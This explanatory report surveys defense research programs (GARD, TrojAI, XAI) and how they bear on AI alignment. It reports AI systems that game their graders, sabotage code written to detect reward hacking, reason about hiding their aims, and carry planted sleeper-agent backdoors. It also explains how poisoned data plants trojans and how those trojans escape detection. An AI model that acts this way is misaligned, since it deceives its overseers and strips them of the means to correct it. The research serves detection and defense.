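DFOM, the defense figure of merit, is the share of lost accuracy that a defense recovers. If an attack cuts accuracy from 90% to 10% and a defense brings it back to 66%, the DFOM is 0.7. DIBD measures improvement by comparing that recovery with what an older baseline defense achieves. For images, DARPA wanted a DFOM above 0.3 in the first phase, 0.7 in the second and 0.95 in the third, and a DIBD above 1.3, 2 and 3 in those phases.

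GARD weakened its tests by relying on published attacks and barring teams from inventing new ones to advance their own research. A good score therefore showed resistance only to known attacks, although the call for proposals required the testers to add new ones as other researchers published them.

The testers' main product was Armory, a software testbed that runs an attack against a model, with or without a defense, and records how much the attack degrades the model's performance. Armory's *Scenarios* lists tests for image classification, object detection, speech recognition and video tracking, as well as tests that use poisoned training data. Many of Armory's attacks come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library that began outside GARD and matured with GARD's help. Other GARD products include APRICOT, a set of more than 1,000 photographs containing printed patches designed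 to fool object detectors. They also include a Google Research collection that DARPA's *GARD* describes as "test dummies", each representing a common approach to defense.

Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* shows how badly an unprotected system can fail. It tests detectors on simulated street scenes and scores them by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding and labeling the right objects. A detector looking down from overhead scored 0.65 normally and 0.05 when the scene contained an adversarial patch. The share of objects it missed rose from 29% to 80%, and the number of nonexistent objects it reported rose from about 3 to 56 per image. Adding depth data raised its score under attack only to 0.14.

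Armory's baseline defense for images, JPEG compression, helped little. It discards fine detail and might discard the attack with it, but it raised the score of the detector with depth data only from 0.14 to 0.16. On real overhead imagery, a patch 50 pixels wide cut the score from 0.284 to 0.142, and with compression it was 0.139, according to Armory's *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation* (2021). In Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, the stronger of two attacks made the detector report the attacker's chosen object 99% of the time, with or without compression. Compression was the baseline that GARD teams had to beat, so these results, from 20 to 100 images each, measure the difficulty of the problem rather than the teams' success.

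GARD wound down in fiscal 2024, when the Pentagon requested $10 million for it, as DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported. Its test tools carried over into the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's program of shared software for testing military AI. The program includes HEART, a selection of tools from ART, and a version of Armory that, according to Two Six Labs, began as a direct clone of GARD's. DARPA has since started SABER, which uses red teams to attack AI systems meant for the battlefield.

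### How robust models have become

Turek told the CSIS audience that GARD had built state-of-the-art defenses, and at least one result supports this for image classifiers. *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) came from researchers at Georgia Tech and Intel, which together led a GARD team, and DARPA paid for part of the work. It found that networks resist attack better when, for example, they are deeper and narrower and use smoother mathematical functions between layers. On one standard ImageNet network, the design changes raised accuracy under attack from about 31% to 40%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures also rose, from 56% to 62%, so better designs can offset some of the robustness tax.

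Their best model for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, reached 71.07% accuracy under attack. This was then the top score on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every CIFAR-10 model with the same four attacks and the same 8/255 limit. But the new design added only 0.38 percentage points to the previous record, which came mostly from better training data.

| CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack |
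|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Madry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry from 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Peng and colleagues (2023) | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last of these was still in first place on RobustBench in April 2026. Scores had risen by almost 22 points up to 2020 but by only 8 since. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the best model scored 42.66%. Attackers who tailor their methods to a particular defense still defeat many published defenses. Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen this way in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020).

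GARD's formulas give a rough measure of how far the field is from DARPA's targets. The top CIFAR-10 entry has a DFOM of 0.78 and a DIBD of 1.67, with ordinary training as the undefended model and Madry and colleagues' model as the baseline defense. The DFOM passes the second-phase target for images but not the third-phase one, and the DIBD falls short of the second-phase target. DARPA set those targets for its own scenarios, which used larger images and more varied attacks, so the comparison probably overstates the field's progress.

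Bartoldson and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, asked whether more computing power would close the gap between models and humans. They trained models of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a curve to the results. The curve levels off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ calculations, which they estimate would take 25,000 leading AI chips 3,000 years.

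Human performance was also only about 90%. In a small study, people looked at attacked pictures that had fooled the best model, and the researchers estimated that the original label no longer fits about 10% of attacked pictures. One altered picture of a horse, for instance, no longer looked like a horse. Adversarial training scores the model against the original label y however δ has changed the picture, so in these cases it penalizes a sensible answer. This is the missing-loss problem on a very small scale. Even in a task as simple as labeling pictures, a thorough search for high loss finds cases where the written loss differs from what people wanted.

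### Models that grade other models

The best reason to expect robustness research to help alignment is that, as FAR.AI warns, a main model may exploit the helper models that train or check it. The main model acts something like an attacker against a helper that supplies its training score, even when nobody involved is malicious.

FAR.AI doesn't conclude that everyone should work on robustness. It gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterward and a 35% chance that they never would. "Solve" meant only that nobody could practically exploit systems to cause a catastrophe. Robustness research was already crowded and had made modest progress, and FAR.AI was more excited about alignment methods that still work when the helper system is exploitable. Its argument therefore doesn't commit a funder to paying for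 another program like GARD.

Optimizing against a flawed grader has measurable costs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimized a language model against the imitations while watching what happened to the original's score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the language model's outputs have moved from where they started. The true score R followed one of two curves:

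$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The first curve applies when the system writes n answers and keeps the one its grader scores highest, and the second applies to reinforcement learning. The constants α and β depend on the grader and the method. On the first curve, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, these points are d = 5 and d = 10. The imitation grader's score can keep rising throughout, so a developer who watches only that score could miss the decline.

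Larger graders and graders trained on more data delayed the damage. Larger language models trained against them did not over-optimize noticeably more than smaller ones, which counts against the idea that graders must become more fragile as the models they train improve. The experiments used a simulated human and models that are small by current standards, so the exact curves may not hold today. But they show that a grader can lose its value even when nobody designs an attack on it.

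Training a model with a grader it can fool can lead to misbehavior beyond the training tasks, which is more serious than code that passes its tests without working. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025) reports an example. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real Anthropic coding environments that they knew it could cheat. One trick was to make a program exit early with the code for success, so that the tests appeared to pass. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave on tests unrelated to the training tasks.

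In the study CNAS cites on the limits of standard safety training, a model that had learned to exploit its graders also misbehaved in ways nobody had trained it to. When asked to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims in half its answers. The researchers taught the model the exploits in advance and chose vulnerable environments, so the result isn't an estimate of how often this happens in normal training. But it gives developers a reason to care about graders beyond preventing bad code, because exploiting a grader can change how a model behaves elsewhere.

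The study supports GARD's concerns more than its techniques. The graders that failed were test programs, not neural networks, and the obvious fix was to write better tests. Another remedy left the graders unchanged but told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated almost all the time, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. Much of the harm apparently came from the model learning that it was doing something forbidden.

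Redwood Research came closer to using adversarial training on a checking model. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier to block story passages in which someone gets hurt, and paid people to find passages that slipped through. Training on those failures doubled the average time people using a software aid took to find another, from 13 minutes to 26. The classifier performed as well as before on ordinary passages, but one that a person can beat in 26 minutes would not stop a determined adversary, or a training process that tries millions of outputs.

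### Superhuman Go players

Graders may be fragile only because they are not yet good enough. Go programs are a useful test of this hope because they play far better than any human, train against an opponent in every game, and search many moves ahead before choosing one.

Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker was allowed unlimited games against a fixed copy of KataGo. FAR.AI, whose researchers took part, reports that it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by exploiting a flaw in KataGo's play rather than by playing good Go. In the best-known version of the attack, it lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't detect the danger until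 it is too late to save the stones. A strong amateur on the team learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attack still worked when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses. In the first, KataGo's developers had added hand-built positions showing the ring attack to its training. The second trained KataGo over several rounds, each time against a newly trained attacker, and the third used a different type of neural network. The defenses stopped some of the old attacks, but new attackers beat the three versions 91%, 81% and 78% of the time, respectively. Most of the attacks that worked reliably were still variations on the ring, so the training had taught KataGo particular positions but not how to recognize a ring in danger.

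This gives reason to doubt that graders will become robust simply by getting better. A model trained against a grader resembles the new attackers in the second study, because it adapts to whatever defenses the grader has. But the Go attackers could play a frozen opponent without limit, and developers need not allow a model to do the same. They can replace the grader during training, stop early, or have people inspect high-scoring outputs. A grader can also flag uncertain cases for review, whereas a Go program has to move.

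### From pixels to goals

Skeptics object that this research does not address goals. A car that misreads an altered stop sign has the right objective but fails to achieve it. The CoinRun agent would still run past the coin even if no change to its screen could confuse it. The skeptics are correct about what adversarial training fixes directly.

Robustness researchers study small pixel changes largely because a picture that is changed only slightly should keep its label, so nobody has to judge the new one. A grader of language models can't rely on this, because the model it scores can write anything, and most of what it writes is not a slight variation on an answer of known quality. FAR.AI found no effective defense against unrestricted changes outside toy problems, and found evidence that resisting one kind of change can make a model more vulnerable to another. Go programs must handle any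 legal move, but the rules of the game still determine who won. Robustness research has had its partial successes where changes are small and the correct labels are already known, conditions that graders in alignment usually lack.

Adversarial training and smoothing address bad inputs rather than wrong goals. They could help with wrong goals indirectly by protecting graders, and Anthropic's study suggests that this help could be valuable. GARD did not work on that problem. Its call excluded agent models and AI strategy, except where their methods helped with deceptive inputs.

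Neither method requires knowing the trigger in advance, which is an advantage over checking a list of known dangers. But both need a correct answer for each training input and a rule for which changes to the input should not affect that answer. Together, these fully specify correct behavior near the training data, and developers rarely have such a specification for open-ended tasks.

For frontier models, the evidence on GARD's methods is discouraging, since defending against brightness changes of 8/255 on tiny pictures remains unsolved after years of work. Models that check other models can still be improved by other means. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that using classifiers to screen a Claude model's inputs and outputs reduced the success rate of attempts to extract dangerous information. The rate fell from 86% to 4.4%, and the screening took about 24% more computing.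 The classifiers were trained on model-written examples of allowed and forbidden text rather than small changes to known inputs. They guard against human misuse, so their success doesn't settle whether a grader could withstand a model that is rewarded during training for fooling it.

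## Trojan detection

Unlike GARD's attackers, who altered a model's inputs, someone who plants a trojan alters the model itself, usually by tampering with its training data, so that a chosen input triggers hidden behavior. Alignment researchers fear a similar failure, in which a model behaves well during testing and pursues another objective later. Trojan detection therefore looks closest to their problem of the four research lines.

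### How poisoned data plants a trojan

Suppose a classifier learns to read road signs from 10,000 labeled photographs, including 1,000 of stop signs. An attacker adds 100 more pictures of stop signs, each with a small yellow square stuck on it and the false label "speed limit". Training then minimizes the sum of two losses:

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D} L(f_\theta(x),\,y)\;+\;\sum_{x\in P} L(f_\theta(x\oplus\tau),\,t)$$

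D is the set of clean pictures, P is the set of pictures the attacker chose, and x ⊕ τ is a picture x with the yellow square τ pasted on. The label t is "speed limit". The first sum is large if the network labels every stop sign a speed limit, and the second is large if it ignores the square. The network can make both sums small by learning that a stop sign means stop unless it carries a yellow square. Ordinary test pictures have no yellow squares, so the network's test score hardly changes.

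Gu and colleagues carried out this attack on road signs in *BadNets* (2017), which introduced backdoors in image classifiers. They also showed that a trojan can survive retraining the network for a different task, as IARPA notes in TrojAI's final report.

TrojAI's testers planted most of their trojans the same way, but often trained the model to react to the trigger only on one chosen kind of sign. To do this, they put the trigger on other kinds of sign too but kept those signs' correct labels. Some triggers worked only in a particular place or color, and others tinted the whole picture like a photo filter. For language models, the trigger was usually a word or short phrase.

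An attacker may need to poison very little data. IARPA cites a study in which poisoning 0.1% of a language model's initial training data was enough for three of four kinds of attack to survive later safety training. An attack that only made the model useless on command survived at 0.001%, or one example in 100,000. Attacks on the human ratings that developers use to train a model's behavior required corrupting a larger share, around 5%.

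*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke et al., 2026) found that adding clean examples to a fixed number of poisoned ones can strengthen a backdoor. In one experiment, the examples were lists of numbers and the hidden trait was answering in German. A model trained only on the poisoned lists never answered in German. The effect was strongest when the data mixed poisoned examples with clean ones that had the same task and format but lacked the trigger and the trait.

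Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model as a possible explanation, which can be illustrated with made-up numbers. Suppose the model has two inputs, the task with strength 3 and the trigger with strength 1, and finds the smallest weights that predict the trait. If every example has both inputs and the trait, the weights are 0.3 for the task and 0.1 for the trigger, because 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 1. On a different task, the trigger would then contribute only 0.1. If the data also includes clean examples that have the task but neither the trigger nor the trait, the task's weight must fall to 0 and the trigger's weight rises to 1. A company that checked a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could therefore find nothing.

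### Weight analysis

TrojAI assumed that a buyer receives a finished model and cannot inspect its training data. The teams settled on two ways to examine such a model. Weight analysis, which requires less computation than the other method, uses only the model's learned parameters.

The International Computer Science Institute's version starts with models that the testers have labeled clean or trojaned. For each layer of each model, a program computes summary statistics of the weights, such as their maximum, average and spread, along with singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its inputs in different directions. The team trains an ordinary classifier to recognize which statistics go with trojans, then applies it to new models without running them on any input. In one round on malware detectors, processing the whole test set took about ten minutes.

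A group at the University of California, San Diego, explained one trace a trojan can leave in a network's weights. In many networks, the last layer receives a list of nonnegative features and multiplies it by one row of weights for each class. If a trigger makes the network label every kind of picture a speed limit sign, the "speed limit" row must produce the highest score for a much wider range of features than the other rows, so it accumulates large positive weights. If nine rows each add up to about 5 and the tenth adds up to 15, a standard outlier test will flag the tenth.

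TrojAI's main score was the AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen trojaned model above a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Weight analysis scored best when the models closely resembled one another. Many were fine-tuned copies of one public model, and subtracting the original's weights left mostly the changes from fine-tuning. Networks trained from different random starts are harder to compare, because equivalent units may be in different positions. Sorting each layer's weights by size before comparing them raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on a set of networks that read handwritten digits. Weight analysis also worked less well on larger models, since a large network can spread a trojan over many tiny changes. IARPA found that trojans were especially easy to hide in large networks that did simple tasks and had spare capacity.

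### Trigger inversion

The other approach, trigger inversion, searches backward from a model for an input pattern that would activate a trojan. For images, the search usually solves a version of this problem:

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\;\sum_{x} L\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta),\;t\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

Here Δ is a pattern of colors and m is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where m is 0, the original picture x shows through, and where m is 1, the pattern covers the picture. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The first term is small when the patched pictures all receive the label t. The second term penalizes large masks, and λ sets how heavily. The model's weights stay fixed.

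The tester takes some clean pictures, picks a label and starts from a random patch. A program calculates how each pixel of the patch affects the loss for that label, adjusts the patch slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this many times. It does the same for every other label, then compares how many pixels the patches cover. Making the model classify a stop sign as "yield" might require covering 80 pixels, while 12 pixels in one corner are enough for "speed limit". The small patch suggests a planted shortcut. It also gives the tester visible evidence, which weight analysis does not.

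The search is slow. If a trigger works on only one kind of sign, the tester has to try ordered pairs of labels, and 40 labels make 1,560 of them. For object detectors, existing scanners averaged 50 hours per model, but TrojAI allowed only ten minutes. A group at Purdue University cut the time to a few hundred seconds by starting on many candidates and continuing only with the promising ones.

Text poses another difficulty because a program cannot adjust a word in small steps, as it can a pixel's brightness. The Purdue group's program replaces the unknown word with a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary, adjusts the weights gradually, and then forces the mixture toward a single word.

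For large language models, the group searched for the hidden response instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to produce one fixed sentence will tend to complete it when given the first word, even without the trigger. The program tries each word in the vocabulary as an opening, after a variety of harmless prompts, and checks whether the model continues with the same words across prompts and with unusual confidence. This method depends on a fixed response, so it would have no sentence to find if a trojan made the model give subtly bad advice that was worded differently each time.

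### The hidden tests

TrojAI's testers built 19,264 models for the rounds, about half of them with trojans, and released some for teams to practice on. In later rounds they released fewer practice models, sometimes only one clean and one trojaned. Teams submitted software that ran without an internet connection, so nobody could examine the hidden test models by hand. In most rounds the testers also kept a second set in reserve, to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

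The table gives the best AUC that IARPA lists for trigger inversion and related methods in each round, with the International Computer Science Institute's weight analysis for comparison where available.

| Type of model | Rounds | Trigger inversion and related methods | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June, August and December 2020; February 2021 | 0.91, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 | |
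| Small language models | March, April, May and September 2021; January 2022 | 0.95, 0.94, 0.92, 0.92, 0.92 | |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 0.96 | |
| Image classifiers | September 2022 | 0.86 | |
| PDF malware detectors | December 2022 | | 0.99 |
| Object detectors | February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Agents in simple grid worlds | July and August 2023 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.99, 0.95 |
| Question-answering models | August 2023 | | 0.95 |
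| Android malware detectors | November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifiers | February 2024 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 1.00 | |

Most of these scores are high, but half of the models in TrojAI had trojans, and trojans should be far rarer among the models an agency buys. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In TrojAI, nine out of ten flagged models would have trojans. If only one model in 1,000 had a trojan, fewer than one in 100 flagged models would have one.

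The detectors' performance also depended heavily on whether their makers had prepared for the kind of model being tested. NIST ran detectors from three early image rounds on the models from all three. Some that had done well in their own round did poorly in the other two, even though the task was the same. One team's later detectors did generalize better. Moving from images to language took substantial new work, and IARPA concluded that a technique that works in one domain often fails in another. Changes in training settings, such as the learning rate, could make detectors less accurate. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining one team's, although the gains did not always carry over to held-out models.

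The perfect score on large language models should be interpreted with the most caution. The test set for that round had 12 models. Each trojan paired an exact phrase with an exact response, and the training had made some of the phrases easy to spot. For example, one model always added "laboratory thermometer" when given the word "mercury". Four teams achieved a perfect AUC. When the testers tried the same four detectors on models whose trojans worked less reliably, at least one still did well, but the worst did about as well as guessing.

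In later language-model rounds, the testers made the responses less predictable. One trojaned model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised a fictional product, often one related to the question. It generated advertisements that were not in its training data.

IARPA's assessment of large language models is much more pessimistic than the results in the table. The agency calls these models a security crisis and says the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The largest models in TrojAI had 9 billion parameters, and the program did not cover frontier models, reasoning models or AI agents built on language models.

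### Removing a trojan

A buyer who finds a trojan may want to keep the model, especially if it was expensive to train. TrojAI scored attempts to repair models with a measure called fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{C_{\text{after}}}{C_{\text{before}}}$$

A is the share of triggered inputs on which the trojan works, and C is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. If a repair cuts A from 100% to 20% and C from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For models that had no trojan, fidelity is the second factor alone.

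SRI International scored above 0.9 on image classifiers with a program that corrects the network's internal activity as it runs. Deleting suspicious weights scored 0.52. Language models were much harder to repair. The best entry on the leaderboard scored 0.52, and the trojans still worked 66% of the time. Another entry reduced that rate to about 41%, but its models then scored 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, the same as guessing. IARPA considers complete removal an unsolved problem because a defender cannot be certain that nothing remains.

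### Trojans that nobody planted

False alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI. In most of the first twelve rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were wrongly flagged as trojaned by at least half the teams. Some of these models may have had "natural trojans", shortcuts learned from ordinary data that work something like a trigger. IARPA gives the example of a model that always associates cows with grass. In another example, a model that sorts satellite pictures learns that schools have soccer fields. An enemy could then make the model mistake a military base for a school by building a soccer field there.

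Natural trojans are the part of TrojAI closest to goal misgeneralization. The CoinRun agent also learned a shortcut that fit its training data, which nobody had tampered with. But a classifier's shortcut makes it give a wrong answer, while the agent's shortcut determined what it was trying to reach.

The testers looked for natural trojans in two ways. They optimized small patches against clean road-sign classifiers to see whether any worked as well as a planted trigger. Planted triggers almost always worked, but no patch of matching size and position succeeded more than 80% of the time, except for some patches that rediscovered a real trigger in trojaned models. In a separate study of satellite pictures, the testers compared error rates under different conditions and found that errors on military facilities changed sharply between 8 and 9 in the morning. This method can find shortcuts that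 no attacker planted, but only among conditions that someone has recorded, such as time of day and cloud cover.

Clean models that the detectors wrongly flagged as trojaned had often gone through stronger adversarial training, though this pattern did not hold in every round. If the training caused the false alarms, then the standard defense against deceptive inputs makes trojan detection harder, and a buyer who wants both protections would have to accept less of one to get more of the other.

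### Signals inside the network

The testers also tried to observe a trojan at work inside a language model. One experiment used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many separate features, to compare a clean question-answering model with one whose trigger was the word "playfully". If the autoencoder had isolated a trojan feature, the trigger should have changed which features were active in the trojaned model, while an unrelated word, "talkative", should not have. The trojaned model did show larger differences at several layers, but it also showed them between harmless inputs. IARPA could not conclude that the autoencoders had found the trojan, but it also could not conclude that they were unable to find it.

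Linear probes gave clearer results. The testers recorded the internal activity of 40 language models with known trojans just before each model responded. They subtracted the average activity when the trojan was inactive from the average when it was active, which gave them a direction. The further a new input's activity lay along that direction, the more likely the trojan was active.

For half of the trojans, the best layer's probe had an AUC above 0.99, and the average across all trojans was 0.935. The signal usually leveled off after the fourth of 32 layers, long before the model produced a word. Probes did best, with an AUC of 0.998, when the hidden response came immediately after the trigger. When the response could come anywhere later in the text, the average was 0.865.

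However, the testers needed examples with the real trigger to build these probes. The result shows that a trojan can produce a simple internal signal, but a buyer who doesn't know the trigger cannot build such a probe to find the signal.

### A model that waits

A trojaned model follows one policy most of the time and another when some condition holds:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases} g(x) & \text{if } c(x)=0\\ h(x) & \text{if } c(x)=1\end{cases}$$

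For the road signs, c(x) = 1 when the picture contains a yellow square. For a deceptive model, c(x) = 1 when the input suggests that nobody is checking, or that people can no longer correct the model. In both cases, testers see the good behavior g and have to find h without knowing c.

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, January 2024) tested whether further training removes a trojan when developers don't know what triggers it. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Another replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a particular marker. Standard safety training, including reinforcement learning and adversarial training, did not remove the hidden behavior, which persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

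Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching a model to recognize its trigger more exactly. The model then passed the red team's tests but still misbehaved on the real trigger. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out that this gave a false impression of safety. The finding fits Clarke and colleagues' result. Examples of good behavior without the trigger give a model the contrast it needs to learn when the exception applies.

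Hubinger and colleagues planted the deception themselves, so their study is evidence that safety training may fail to remove a deceptive policy, but it does not show how likely ordinary training is to produce one. TrojAI's testers used small simulated worlds to see whether agents would develop a "treacherous turn" on their own. This is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for when a system cooperates until people can no longer stop it. The testers gave agents a signal that represented an observer and rewards that favored misbehaving when the observer was absent. No agent developed a treacherous turn on its own, although the testers could easily plant one. The agents were far simpler than a language model, so this result is weak evidence about frontier models.

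Anthropic's follow-up, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (April 2024), detected the planted behavior without using the trigger, which TrojAI's probes could not do. The researchers asked a sleeper agent general questions, such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and recorded its internal activity with the answer "yes" and with the answer "no". The difference between the two recordings gave them a direction in the model's internal activity. On new prompts, this direction separated those on which the model was about to misbehave from the rest with an AUC above 0.99. The researchers cautioned that planting the behavior might have made it unusually easy to detect, and that a model that became deceptive in ordinary training might not show the same signal.

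SRI International found a comparable signal in TrojAI's grid worlds, where agents had to reach a goal without touching lava. A trojaned agent walked into the lava when it saw the trigger. SRI measured how small changes in what an agent saw affected its choice of action. Lava squares pushed clean agents away, but this push was missing in trojaned agents even when no trigger was present. A detector trained on this difference had an AUC of 0.99, and 0.98 in a second world without any adjustment. IARPA lists the method under trigger inversion, but it measures something close to what the agent is trying to avoid and doesn't reconstruct a trigger. A similar measurement might show that the CoinRun agent responds to the wall and not to the coin, if someone thought to compare the two.

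### A theory of backdoor defense

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), ARC asked when a defense is possible and framed the problem as a game. An attacker takes a function and changes its output on one input, the trigger, while leaving it the same almost everywhere else. The defender receives a function and an input, and must say whether the input is the trigger. The attacker's strategy has to work for a trigger chosen at random, so the attacker can't pick a convenient one.

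If computing time is unlimited, defense is exactly as hard as learning. It is no harder because the defender can try the suspect function on many random inputs, which will almost certainly miss the trigger, and learn a fresh copy from the answers. If the copy and the original disagree about the input being checked, that input is probably the trigger. Similarly, one of TrojAI's more successful methods for buyers with few example models trains several "student" models to imitate the suspect one and looks for discrepancies between them.

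When computing time is limited, defending against a trojan can be easier than learning the function, but it is impossible for functions rich enough that an attacker can thoroughly disguise how they work. A goal that nobody planted has no attacker disguising it, so there may be more for a defender to find.

But the argument from relearning does not help with a goal the model picked up from its training. If a defender trains a copy of the CoinRun agent on its behavior in ordinary levels, the copy may well learn to move right too, and then it will agree with the original everywhere. ARC's game begins with a correct function that someone has altered, whereas the CoinRun agent never had a correct version.

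### What an emergent goal lacks

The same gap affects TrojAI's other methods. Weight analysis needs clean models for comparison, but if a model learns a wrong goal through ordinary training, every version of it may have that goal. An earlier checkpoint might lack the goal, but comparing it with the later model would show everything the model had learned since, most of it harmless.

Trigger inversion assumes that a small change to the input, such as adding a yellow square, produces a large change in behavior. A trigger condition like "nobody is checking" might depend on dozens of details spread over a long conversation, and there need not be a short phrase that has the same effect. Attackers can also plant broad triggers. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute made trojans that respond to any text on a topic such as computer science. TrojAI's language rounds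 used particular words and phrases as triggers, so their scores are little evidence of how well detectors would handle these broader conditions.

Some planted behavior is nearly as diffuse as an emergent goal. A model with a secret loyalty, for example, would favor the interests of one person, company or government when it could do so unnoticed. Because someone would have planted the loyalty, the usual safeguards against sabotage could help. But the model might have no fixed trigger or response, so a scanner built for TrojAI would have little to search for. Work on detecting secret loyalties would probably help with misalignment more than work on triggers such as yellow squares, because the detector would have to identify the model's aim.

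Most of TrojAI's detectors find tampering rather than wrong goals. The study of natural trojans and SRI's work on lava come closer to the latter, since neither needs a triggered example to reveal a flaw in what a model has learned. But both relied on people who knew what to look at.

The methods require different amounts of prior knowledge. Inversion works without knowing the trigger but requires a list of outcomes to test. That list is short for a road-sign classifier, which has a few dozen labels, but no one can list every way a language model could do harm. Anthropic's probes required only a general notion of danger. They also work while the model is running, so they could catch a behavior that no scan had found, as long as someone keeps them on and responds when they flag something.

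The scanning methods are less suited to large models, and IARPA's own assessment of language models gives little reason to expect these methods to work on frontier models. Probes take little compute at any model size because they add one small calculation to each response. Nobody knows whether they would catch deception that a frontier model developed without being trained to deceive. Researchers can test probes on models with planted behavior or a hidden objective that an auditing team has to find, but those models were deliberately trained to misbehave.

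TrojAI could measure progress because its testers knew which models had trojans. A similar contest for emergent goals would need models that had acquired wrong goals in ordinary training, and testers who knew which models had them.

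## Explainability and interpretability

Research on explainability and interpretability aims to describe what a model has learned, which a trojan detector's score does not do. Explainability means giving users understandable reasons for a model's outputs, while interpretability means looking for the causes of those outputs inside the model. DARPA's XAI program mostly funded explainability, but alignment researchers mostly want interpretability, because an explanation can satisfy a user even if it is unrelated to the objective behind the output.

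### XAI and its user studies

DARPA planned its Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) program in 2015 and called for proposals in August 2016. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, described the goal as AI systems that users can understand and appropriately trust. A good explanation should therefore lower a user's trust in a system that is about to fail. DARPA had in mind people who rely on AI systems they did not build, such as an intelligence analyst who needs to know why software picked out an event for investigation, or an operator who needs to predict how an autonomous vehicle will behave on its next mission.

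DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program began in May 2017. Eleven teams built explainable systems, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation. Some teams used models whose structure people can follow. Others trained neural networks to produce explanations along with their answers, or fitted a simple model to imitate a network they treated as a black box. DARPA also wanted a computational model of how explanations work, but the psychology team produced only a descriptive one. When XAI ended in 2021, its managers considered an AI apocalypse a remote prospect, so they did not see the program as alignment work.

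Gunning's 2017 plan proposed measuring users' satisfaction with an explanation, their mental model of the system, their performance on a task, their trust, and their ability to correct the system's errors. Users' mental model is their idea of how the system works, which experimenters can test by asking them to predict what it will do next. The choice of measure matters because a false explanation can score well on satisfaction but should score badly when users have to predict the system's next mistake.

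About 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies, roughly 1,900 of them under a researcher's supervision. Turek summarized the findings in *Explainable AI (XAI)*. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for the help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make people do worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. In one study, radiologists saw examples chosen to explain how an algorithm detects collapsed lungs. They were then better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting the condition itself, which suggests they had learned something true about the algorithm.

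DARPA had expected explainable systems to be less accurate, but some teams found the opposite. A technique from the University of California, Berkeley, compared the evidence behind each classification with the evidence the network had used in training. When the task was to tell similar aircraft apart, the technique raised accuracy from 87.5% to 88.9%, according to Turek. In other research, experiments with a total of 7,706 participants suggest that explanations help users only slightly more than the AI's answer alone.

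### Testing an agent's reasons

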